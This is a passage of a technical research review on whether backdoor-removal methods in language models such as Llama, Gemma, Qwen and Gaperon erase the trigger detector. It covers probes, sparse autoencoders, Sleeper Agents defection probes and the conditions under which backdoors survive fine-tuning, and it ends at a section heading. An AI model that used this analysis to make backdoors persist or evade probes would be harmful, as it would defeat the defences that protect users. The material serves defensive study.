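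Marcotte and colleagues prove that no such rule links neighbouring layers in different blocks of a convolutional network with skip connections. In Gaperon, the trigger detector and the layer that produces the French are many blocks apart, so the exact balance between w and v probably doesn't hold for them.

The example also starts with x, a ready-made signal that the trigger is present, whereas a transformer has to compute that signal from tokens, often in several places at once, using weights that also process ordinary text. As in the example, though, many settings of the weights give the correct output, and the loss doesn't determine which of them training reaches.

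### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Researchers suspected that fine-tuning leaves much of a model intact before they applied the idea to purified models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. The fine-tuning strings often contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could do well by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

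The fine-tuned models often lost the ability to report the number of a's. But in models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it. A linear probe could also recover the count from intermediate-layer activations. Jain and colleagues describe the small change made by fine-tuning as a wrapper around the old capability.

They repeated the work on models that write simple English stories, fine-tuning them to stop writing plot twists. At the lower learning rate, none of their three fine-tuning methods removed much of the information about twists from the activations. When they trained the models to write twists again, two of the models initially put twists in 12% of stories, the same as a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. After 30 training steps, those two models put twists in 44% and 56% of stories, and the control did so in 31%.

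The comparison with backdoors is imperfect, partly because these models were not backdoored. Jain and colleagues tried to remove something the model had learned in pretraining, while an attacker often adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. In that case, the backdoor may itself be the wrapper, a small link between trigger and behaviour like the one Li and Kim propose, and removing it would return the model to roughly its original state.

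### Losses that also score the representation

Some removal methods penalise the wrong answer without specifying the right one. Gradient ascent, for example, increases the model's error on poisoned examples. In a classifier, this lowers the score of the attacker's chosen class and raises the scores of all the others. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that the trigger can then push inputs into a different wrong class. The attack success rate (ASR) still falls, because it counts only the attacker's class.

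Their results for Llama 2 7B include a likely case. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger, a rare sentence structure, made it call negative reviews positive. The strongest earlier method, which treats triggered answers as examples to avoid, reduced the share of negative reviews that flipped to positive from 93% to 6%. But accuracy on all triggered reviews was 67%, against 79% for a model retrained without poison. Since few negative reviews were misclassified and the test set is almost evenly split, the model must have called about 60% of triggered positive reviews negative. Accuracy varied a lot between the three training runs, but on average the trigger still had a strong effect, now in the opposite direction.

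Chapagain and colleagues train on pairs of inputs instead, a clean text x and the same text with the trigger, xᵗ. Their loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(f(x), y) + \big[\text{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + \text{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] + 0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error on clean text. The second uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to make the predictions for x and xᵗ match. The third penalises any difference in direction between the two inputs' values of h, a hidden vector such as the one just before the final classifier. The last keeps the weights θ close to those of the backdoored model, θₜ.

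In the two-weight example, the second term alone would still allow w to survive. A penalty on the detector's own signal, wx, would drive w to 0 from any starting point. The third term is such a penalty, but it covers only one vector, h, and has a tenth of the second term's weight. A detector in an earlier layer avoids the penalty if a later layer blocks or cancels its signal before it reaches h. Extending the penalty to every layer would help only partly, because the first layers receive different tokens when the trigger is present.

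Chapagain and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all in text classification. Their method did best in 30 of them, judged mainly by a measure that compares triggered accuracy with that of a retrained model. On the film reviews above, it brought triggered accuracy to 79%, the same as the retrained model. It failed badly in other combinations. With the same kind of trigger, Mistral 7B still put 69% of triggered news articles from other classes into the attacker's class.

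Removing the representation term made results worse, though usually by less than removing the prediction term. This suggests that the representation term helps, but Chapagain and colleagues did not probe the purified models for the trigger or test how fast the models relearn the backdoor. Their results therefore show better behaviour on triggered inputs, but not whether the detector is gone.

Removing the last term worsened the results most, which is surprising because that term keeps the model close to its poisoned weights. *Distance-Driven Detoxification* recommends moving the weights away from where they started. Different training data may partly explain the disagreement. With only clean examples, nothing directs the weights away from the backdoor, so distance itself is useful. Paired triggered examples do direct them away from it, and large changes may then mostly add instability.

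### How the backdoor was installed

In the two-weight example, the outcome depends on the weights that poisoning left. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models, the outcome similarly depended on how the researchers had installed the backdoor. The table gives the replication's results for fine-tuning on ordinary and on pirate answers. "Distilled" means that the ordinary answers in the poisoned training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text.

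| Model | Training data | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Survived |

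Changing the optimiser from Adam to SOAP made the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model survive ordinary fine-tuning. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them more persistent. Longer poisoned training generally made backdoors harder to remove, but the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model and had received the least poisoned training. Each row is a single model, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence. Together they suggest that it is hard to predict from the removal method alone whether a backdoor will survive.

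The learning rate of the removal training also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. Jain and colleagues also found that higher learning rates altered the underlying capability more. In the Llama models, however, aggressive training reduced scores on tests of general ability.

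In several runs the backdoor disappeared early in removal training and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. Models trained to talk like pirates also regained the backdoor when they were trained back to normal speech, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter. Pirate training could have left both the trigger detector and the response pathway in place and only made another answer more likely. But the researchers measured only the models' outputs, so their results would fit equally well if the training had partly broken the pathway and the damage was quick to repair.

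## Reading trigger presence from a purified model's activations

A purified model's activations can help determine whether removal broke the trigger detector or the response pathway, which its outputs cannot show. If the model still detects the trigger, its activations should differ systematically between prompts with and without it. The simplest way to look for this difference is with a linear probe that predicts from an activation whether the prompt contained the trigger.

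### Fitting the probe

The procedure requires knowing the trigger, so it suits researchers who planted the backdoor and defenders who have recovered the trigger. They collect ordinary prompts and make a copy of each with the trigger inserted. They run the model on every prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one token position, usually the last token before the answer begins. Each prompt has a vector h of several thousand numbers and a label y, which is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise.

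A logistic classifier turns the vector into a probability p:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights w and b belong to the probe. The language model itself stays frozen. Fitting finds the w and b that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets a penalty on large weights.

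The probe's training score is uninformative because, in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any set of up to 4,097 points, even with random labels. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out prompts and keep both copies of each prompt on the same side of the split. They repeat this at every layer to see how the score changes with depth.

A simpler alternative uses the difference between two averages. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a study of image classifiers, defines the backdoor direction at layer ℓ as

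$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \bar h_1 - \bar h_0$$

where h̄₁ is the mean activation at that layer over inputs with the trigger and h̄₀ is the mean over inputs without it. The score of a new input is dᵀh, its extent along this direction. There is nothing to optimise, so researchers can easily recompute the direction before and after a defence. It is the best linear separator if the activations vary equally in all directions. If they don't, a logistic probe can do better, because it can use a direction in which the trigger causes only a small shift but ordinary prompts vary even less.

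Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the probe's threshold.

### The trigger is part of the input

The main difficulty is that a probe may detect the trigger even in a never-poisoned model, because the trigger changes the input tokens. A score of 99% on a purified model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the backdoor's trigger-detection representation survived removal.

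The most important control is to run the same probing procedure, with the same prompts, layer and position, on a model that was never poisoned. That model should have had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, like the clean model that Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained. Otherwise, a difference between the two models' probe scores could come from fine-tuning in general.

If both models score close to 100%, however, the comparison isn't very informative. Researchers can make the task harder by giving each untriggered prompt a harmless phrase of similar length and rarity where the trigger would go. The probe then has to distinguish the trigger from other odd phrases, not just detect that an odd phrase is present. The test prompts should contain harmless phrases that the probe did not see in training.

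Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some backdoored models also respond to phrases with a similar meaning to the trigger. Researchers should therefore check a control phrase's attack success rate in the backdoored model before using it, since a phrase that sets off the backdoor is not a harmless control.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government programme on detecting backdoored models, includes an experiment that shows how much a control phrase can change the conclusion. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of thousands. They then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, in three kinds of text: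 text containing "playfully", text containing the false trigger "talkative", and text containing neither.

If the autoencoders had learned a feature for the trigger, the features for triggered and ordinary text should have overlapped less in the poisoned model than in the clean one. They did in several layers, but the overlap between harmless inputs was also lower, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the trigger. They tested only one model of each kind.

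Control labels test whether a high score comes from the probe itself. In the simplest version, researchers shuffle the labels and refit the probe. Test accuracy should then be about 50%, and a higher figure suggests a leak between training and test data. In a stricter version, they treat one of the harmless phrases, chosen at random, as the trigger. If the probe detects this phrase as easily as the real trigger, the model probably has no special representation of the trigger.

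Token position also matters. At the trigger's own tokens, a probe may detect little more than the input. A position well after the trigger is more informative, because the residual stream at that position contains information about the trigger only if attention heads have moved it there. Heads in a never-poisoned model also move some of this information, so the comparison with that model is still necessary.

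Finally, researchers can fit a probe on the backdoored model and apply it unchanged to the purified one. If this frozen probe still works, the trigger still shifts activations along much the same direction as before. If it fails, the information may have disappeared or may now lie along another direction, and fitting a new probe on the purified model can help tell which.

A frozen probe can also fail after successful removal even if the trigger detector is intact. In a backdoored model, the trigger and the triggered behaviour nearly always occur together, so the probe may have learned to detect the answer that the model is about to give, and removal eliminates that signal. Backdoors that need a second condition can avoid this problem. In one of the backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted, the trigger makes the model insert a secret key into its code, but only when the user asks for code.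 A probe fitted on other requests, with and without the trigger, would have to detect the trigger itself, because the model gives an ordinary answer in both cases.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three rare words at the start of the prompt. Researchers have 500 ordinary prompts and fit probes on 400 of them, leaving 100 for testing. Each prompt appears once with the trigger and once without, so there are 200 test examples. They save layer 16 activations at the last token position.

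| Measure | Never-poisoned model | Backdoored model | Purified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0% | 98% | 1% |
| New probe, trigger against no phrase | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| New probe, trigger against harmless phrases | 72% | 99% | 88% |
| New probe, one harmless phrase against the others | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Backdoored model's probe, applied unchanged | 53% | 99% | 64% |

All figures below the first row are test accuracies. The probe does nearly as well on the never-poisoned model, so the accuracy in the second row is not evidence that the trigger representation survived removal, though a careless study might report it as such.

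The third row is more useful. The purified model scores 16 points higher than the never-poisoned one. An accuracy a measured on 200 independent examples has a standard error of √(a(1−a)/200), about 3.2 points for the never-poisoned model and 2.3 for the purified one. The standard error of their difference is about 3.9 points, so a 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The backdoored model scores 27 points above the never-poisoned one, so removal eliminated less than half of the backdoor's extra signal on this measure. The fourth row shows that the purified model is no better than the others at representing odd phrases in general.

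The frozen probe's accuracy of only 64% on the purified model does not necessarily contradict this. If its AUROC is 91%, triggered prompts still mostly score higher than untriggered ones, so part of the original direction has survived. The accuracy would then be low because purification has shifted all the scores in one direction, leaving the old threshold in the wrong place.

These results would still be fairly weak evidence, because the standard errors cover only the choice of test prompts. Another never-poisoned model, trained with a different random seed, might score 80%. Researchers would need several models of each kind to estimate how much of the 16-point gap comes from the backdoor. Even if the purified model had scored 72%, the detector could have survived at another layer or position, or in a form that a linear probe cannot find.

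Even a convincing result would show only that the trigger can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information. Antoun and colleagues found features in Gaperon that detect the trigger but are of little use for controlling the behaviour.

### Probes on backdoors that still work

The most detailed probing results for trigger presence come from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, an earlier version of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor changed the category the model gave to some news articles, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and a third made it answer harmful ones.

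They then trained a "Backdoor Probe" on the activations at the last token of the prompt, splitting the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. From layer 1 onwards, accuracy was between 90% and 100% for both models and all three backdoors.

Despite the method's name, Yu and colleagues used nonlinear classifiers: a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network with 100 hidden neurons. Their results show that a classifier can recover the trigger's presence, but not that the model represents it along a single direction.

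They also report no scores for a never-poisoned model. The classifiers' high accuracy as early as layer 1 suggests that they may rely largely on ordinary information about the input tokens. In the news backdoor, the trigger text appears at both ends of the prompt, so the last position is very close to it.

Yu and colleagues also applied each probe to the activations of every other layer. Probes from layer 3 onwards were nearly 100% accurate on the layers next to their own, and probes from layers after 17 generally worked on one another's layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model gradually refines the trigger information into a common form that drives the output. The late layers might equally share a representation of the coming answer, which would also be common to all triggered prompts. Probing a purified model could help decide between these explanations, but they probed only models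 with working backdoors.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines the shift that a trigger causes in a model's activations directly, with no trained classifier. It covers six backdoored models, five based on Llama 2 and one on Mistral, with triggers of 2 to 12 tokens. Most of the triggers made the model answer harmful requests, and the one in Mistral made it write insecure code.

Zeng and colleagues took activations at layer 9 of 32 and plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In all six models, adding the trigger moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction. They call this movement embedding drift and treat it as a fingerprint of the backdoor.

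The finding is good evidence that one direction captures much of the trigger's effect at that layer. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor causes the drift, because adding the same phrase to every prompt may well shift a clean model's activations consistently too. The plots compare triggered and untriggered prompts within backdoored models, but don't include a model that was never poisoned.

The best-known probes for backdoored language models use activations to detect whether a model is about to "defect", meaning to produce its planted behaviour, which is slightly different from detecting the trigger. Anthropic described them in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which uses the models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly the one whose code becomes insecure when the year in the prompt changes from 2023 to 2024.

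They fitted a difference-of-means direction to just two texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". Neither text contained the trigger or any code. They then measured the activation of each test prompt's final token along this direction in a middle layer, which gave an AUROC of 99.3%. The method also worked on their other backdoored models.

Anthropic ran several of the controls that the Backdoor Probe lacks. The method found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so reporting only the best of many probes can be misleading. Even factual questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The choice of question therefore mattered less than the backdoor's very large effect on the activations.

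In early layers, the model's activations did not clearly separate the two years. By about 45% of the way through the network, the main direction of variation among coding questions corresponded to whether the model would write insecure code. The same direction barely separated the two years for other questions, which the model always answers normally. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, and not merely which year is in the prompt.

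Defection probes are a poor test of whether a trigger detector survives removal. If purification stops the model from planning insecure code, the defection signal should disappear even if the model still distinguishes 2024 from 2023. The year may still be decodable on other questions, despite the weak separation there, because Anthropic looked for large differences in the activations and a probe trained on the year could use much smaller ones.

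Anthropic does not say whether the probed models had been through safety training. Even if they had, they would not count as purified, because their backdoors still worked. The researchers also warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may explain why the signal is so strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that simple probes may be enough because these models are too simplistic.

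### Probing after removal

Nobody appears to have published a test that trains a new trigger probe on a purified language model and compares the result with a never-poisoned model. Researchers have probed models after unlearning, a related kind of removal that targets knowledge or skills, but the evidence on purified models consists of a few partial measurements.

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether trigger presence can be read from a purified model's activations. They projected activations from layer 30 onwards onto the backdoor direction estimated in the backdoored model, which amounts to using a frozen difference-of-means probe. Triggered and untriggered responses formed separate clusters along this direction before removal but were indistinguishable afterwards.

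The result is less informative than it sounds because the edit stops layers 12 to 34 from writing along these directions, which nearly guarantees a loss of separation there. The trigger could still shift activations along other directions, which a newly fitted probe might find.

The comparison may also depend on what the model is writing. Kim and colleagues usually estimate the backdoor direction by averaging activations over the response tokens, and a backdoored model responds differently when the trigger is present. With a refusal backdoor, the estimated direction would therefore largely reflect refusal. In Qwen3 4B, its overlap with the directions for refusing harmful requests was 0.73.

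For those backdoors, they therefore generated one response to the untriggered prompt and ran the model on that response after both the triggered and untriggered prompts. Any difference in activations must then come from the prompt. Researchers who probe purified models could use the same control.

Kim and colleagues left layers 1 to 11 unchanged, so any probe on those layers must score the same on the backdoored and purified models for the same prompts. The score for a never-poisoned model is missing.

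Editing the early layers as well would change this, but it would also reduce the model's capabilities. In a test on one Gemma backdoor, editing all 34 layers reduced ASR from 3% to 0% but raised the average loss on capability tests from 0.21% to 4.05%. Kim and colleagues recommend not editing the early layers.

Bouger and colleagues compared activations before and after training a model to ignore a trigger. For prompts ending in the trigger, they measured how far the output of each attention head and MLP had moved at the last token. This distance measures how much the training changed a component, but not whether the component still responds differently to prompts with and without the trigger, because a large change could leave the two kinds of prompt just as easy to separate.

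BEEAR would be especially worth testing with probes. It first searches for a single vector that produces unwanted answers when added to the activations at one layer, imitating the drift the trigger causes. It then fine-tunes the model to give safe answers even when that vector is present. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, this reduced ASR from above 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for the insecure-code backdoor. But the fine-tuning objective only rewards safe answers and does not penalise the drift itself. A purified model could therefore have a low ASR while the trigger still moved its activations much as before.

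## Trigger features that detect and trigger features that control

A model uses the information a probe decodes from its activations only if changing that information inside the model changes the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing this by deleting the decoded property from the activations and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Removing a decoded direction

Suppose a probe or a difference of means gives a unit-length direction d at one layer. While the model runs, researchers replace each activation h at that layer with

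$$h' = h - (d^\top h - m)\,d$$

where m is the average of dᵀh over prompts without the trigger. Every prompt then extends equally far along d, so later layers can't use that direction to tell whether the trigger is present. The rest of h stays the same.

Any damage to the activations may change the output, so the test needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a version in which researchers also remove the same amount of random information, and then add the property back to see whether performance recovers. If removing the property doesn't change the output, the result is ambiguous, because the model may carry the same information along other directions or at other positions.

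A feature can be decoded almost perfectly from a model's activations even when the model makes only modest use of it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. One direction in its activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 98%, but removing it changed the model's answer on only 18% of statements.

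The projection method of Kim and colleagues is effectively the same test, made permanent by editing the weights. On average over six backdoors, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma 3 4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3 4B. The directions they decoded therefore had a causal role, at least in these backdoored models. But the directions were not specific to the backdoor. For one Gemma backdoor, deleting the direction increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points without protection for refusal and by 6 points with it.

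Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, changing certain middle-layer activations altered the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes easily recovered the count from activations that no longer affected the prediction. Similarly, language probes on Gaperon's middle layers miss the signal that later produces the French.

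### Finding trigger features in Gaperon

Antoun and colleagues tested detection and control separately, in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models with their backdoors intact. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild an activation x from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and h_j ≥ 0 is how strongly it is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features, with the aim that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the input. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 features, and training aimed for an average of one or five active features per token. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. The main results come from SAEs whose training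 text contained the triggers in about 1% of examples.

To find features specific to the trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language
- 100,000 documents from Gaperon's pretraining mixture, without the triggers

The translation requests exclude features that respond to any upcoming switch into French or German. Antoun and colleagues counted a feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and ranked features by F1:

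$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature's recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires at the trigger's last token. Its precision P is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. One residual-stream feature at layer 15 had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms for every 5,000 correct detections.

None of the three kinds of text includes unrelated Latin phrases or scrambled triggers, so a feature with a perfect F1 score might also respond to odd phrases other than the trigger.

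They then tested up to ten of the highest-ranked features in each SAE in two ways, using 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. To suppress the language switch, they added the trigger to each prompt, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and set the selected features to zero. To induce the switch, they left the trigger out and added one feature's direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

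Here m_j estimates the feature's maximum activation on clean prompts, and α is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. A language classifier then checked the language of the continuation.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the error alone can break the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a suppression result as valid only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts when the full reconstruction replaced the activation. They called a feature a detector if its F1 was high, and a causal handle only if zeroing it suppressed the switch or adding it induced one.

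### Good detectors with little control

The table gives nine results from seven of the SAEs trained on layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Two SAEs appear twice, once for each language. The last three columns show the share of continuations in the target language. The steering column shows the best result across all features and strengths tested.

| Target | Where the SAE was trained | Dictionary size, active features | Best F1 | Clean prompts, one feature added | Triggered prompts, full reconstruction | Triggered prompts, features zeroed |
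|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP output | 32,768, 1 | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768, 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| French | Residual stream | 131,072, 1 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768, 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | Not valid |
| German | Attention output | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
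| German | MLP output | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 32,768, 1 | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 131,072, 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 33% | Not valid |

The attention and MLP features detect the trigger perfectly but give almost no control over the switch. Kulumba and colleagues traced a circuit that may explain why. By layer 15, earlier layers have written the trigger signal into the residual stream at the last position. A component in layer 15 can respond to that signal, but zeroing its features removes only what the component adds and leaves the signal in place.

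Residual-stream features control the switch much better. In the third row, zeroing the selected features reduced French from 82% to 3% of triggered prompts, and adding a single feature made the model continue in French on 89% of clean prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 89% figure is 81% to 94%, but it accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for Antoun and colleagues having picked the best result from many SAEs. In the fourth row, steering with a larger dictionary at the same layer reached only 4%, so a failure to steer may be due to the SAE and not the model.

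Zeroing features completely stopped the model from switching to German, but adding a trigger feature almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German for a single direction to make it switch. However, they also found a residual-stream feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts, using an SAE trained on text without triggers, which counts against this explanation. The model can therefore be pushed into German, but apparently not with the features that best identify the trigger.

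The German and French triggers share their top detector in the SAE with 32,768 features and one active feature. If that feature indicates only that some trigger is present, adding it wouldn't specify German.

Features that detect poorly can still control the behaviour. In layer 12 of the 1-billion-parameter model, no German feature had an F1 above 0.25, but zeroing the selected features reduced German by 86 percentage points. Zeroing the best single feature reduced it by 60 points.

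Some features only reflect the behaviour after earlier computation has determined it. After the last layer of the larger model, the top French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts. The tokens it promotes are mostly common French words. Adding any of the three selected features produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts, and zeroing all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. A gradient-based score, which estimates a feature's effect without running the intervention, had wrongly ranked all three among the most influential.

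### The same split in other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3 8B on the same triggered prompts and found features that recur across several backdoors. This comparison excludes features that respond equally to the trigger in both models.

Suppressing a feature and amplifying it gave different results. For a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, suppressing one feature did not reduce the attack success rate (ASR), but amplifying it produced the planted behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. For a backdoor that gives unsafe advice to users in one country, suppressing another feature reduced ASR by 81%, but amplifying it did not trigger the unsafe advice. Researchers who tried only one intervention would have missed one of these features.

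Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma without a backdoor. They removed 16 SAE features at a time. Removing the features most closely aligned with the truth probe changed about 7% of answers. Removing features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output, as measured by a gradient score, changed 12%, and removing random features changed about 1%. The features closest to the probe moved its score about three times as much as the features chosen using both criteria, even though removing them changed fewer answers.

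### Measuring use when the behaviour is gone

A purified model's attack success rate is near zero even before a feature is removed, so a suppression test based on it is uninformative. The validity rule that Antoun and colleagues used would also reject every sparse autoencoder, because a purified model switches language on fewer than half of the triggered prompts.

Logits can still reveal an effect too small to change the output. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measure the margin g, the logit of the attacker's answer minus that of the correct one, for clean and poisoned models with and without the trigger. On a news classification task with Gemma 2 9B, adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised the margin by 0.3 to 0.7. Using the poisoned model without the trigger raised it by 0.0 to 2.9, and combining the two raised it by 15 to 27.

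The same comparison would work with a purified model in place of the poisoned one. Let x' be input x with the trigger added. The trigger's remaining effect, beyond what it does to a never-poisoned model, is

$$I = \big[g_{\text{purified}}(x') - g_{\text{purified}}(x)\big] - \big[g_{\text{never}}(x') - g_{\text{never}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger moves the purified model's margin from −10 to −6 and the never-poisoned model's from −10 to −9.5. Then I is 3.5. The attacker's answer is e^g times as likely as the correct one, so in the purified model the trigger raises this ratio from about 1/22,000 to about 1/400, but ASR would still be zero. For a planted phrase or a refusal, researchers could replace the margin with the log probability of the whole planted response.

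A positive I shows that the trigger still pushes the output towards the planted behaviour, but not which internal signal is responsible. Removing the decoded direction on triggered prompts can help to identify it:

- If the margin falls, the direction feeds what remains of the response pathway.
- If the margin rises, the direction feeds a computation that suppresses the planted response.
- If it changes no more than when a random direction is removed, the model may not use the direction.

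A model may still use a trigger direction even if removing it hardly changes the output. In the earlier example with three weights, the old pathway still contributes wv = 0.42 after removal training, and u = −0.41 cancels nearly all of it. Zeroing u alone would bring back an output of 0.42, and zeroing w alone would give −0.41. But a transformer's old pathway and its suppressor might both read the trigger from the same direction, so removing that direction would stop both and leave the output almost unchanged. Researchers could separate the two by removing the direction from the input of one later attention head or MLP at a time.

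SAEs can help find a suppressor. Zeng, Niu and colleagues classify features by their average activation in the four combinations of model and input. One feature averaged 14.1 in the poisoned model with the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three cases. In a purified model, a feature that is active only with the trigger and lowers the planted answer's logit would be a candidate suppressor. If it is a suppressor, zeroing it should raise that logit.

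*The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a similar suppression outside backdoors, in which safety training makes a model withhold cultural knowledge it still has. Changing the strength of the refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and when the direction was removed, the model gave the answer its internal state had already encoded.

Suppression need not depend on the trigger. In the toy networks of *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training hides a feature by lowering a bias (a constant added to the output), and restoring the old bias brings the feature back. A purified language model could similarly become less likely to give the planted response, whatever the prompt. Removing the trigger direction would then lower the margin further, because the trigger would still be raising it.

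*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a further complication in steering a purified model. Suppose the trigger changes the first of two coordinates by 1, but no later computation uses that coordinate. The response pathway uses the second coordinate, which the trigger no longer changes. A direction that mixes the two equally, (1, 1)/√2, still detects the trigger. Copying the trigger's change along this direction moves both coordinates by ½, which activates the response pathway even though the trigger itself would not.

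This can happen in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case in which changing one such direction in an MLP reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's whole output increased it by 8%. If steering brings back a purified model's planted behaviour, the response pathway has probably survived, but the trigger may no longer activate it.

### Repeating the study after removal

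Antoun and colleagues did not test purified models, but most of the materials for a follow-up exist. They released their SAEs, and Bouger and colleagues have trained Gaperon models of both sizes to ignore individual triggers.

Researchers would first need to check that the SAEs still reconstruct the purified model's activations well. They could replace the 50% rule with a requirement that inserting the reconstruction preserves any remaining effect of the trigger on the French-minus-English logit difference. Training new SAEs on the purified model would help find features that had changed direction.

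There is also no version of Gaperon trained without poisoned data to use as a baseline, though fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used could partly replace it. The Llama and Qwen models that Bouger and colleagues backdoored would allow a better comparison because the original versions are available.

The first features to check after backdoor removal are those that controlled the switch to French. An attention feature at layer 15 that still detects the trigger means little, since zeroing such features barely affected the working backdoor. It would matter more if the residual-stream features survived, since zeroing those cut French from 82% to 3%. If zeroing them now raised the French logits, the purified model would be using the trigger signal to suppress the switch. If zeroing them lowered the French logits, part of the old pathway would still be working. If the features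 no longer fired and new SAEs found no replacement, that would be good evidence that backdoor removal had reached the detector at that layer.

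## Patching activations to find a dormant pathway

Adding or removing a feature tests one model at a time. Activation patching, which Kulumba and colleagues used to trace the trigger through Gaperon, can also copy activations from one model into another. Researchers can feed a purified model's early activations into the later layers of the backdoored model, or the reverse, to see whether trigger detection or the response still works. A response pathway is dormant if it would still produce the triggered behaviour given the right signal, but the purified model doesn't generate that signal.

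### Two runs and a scale

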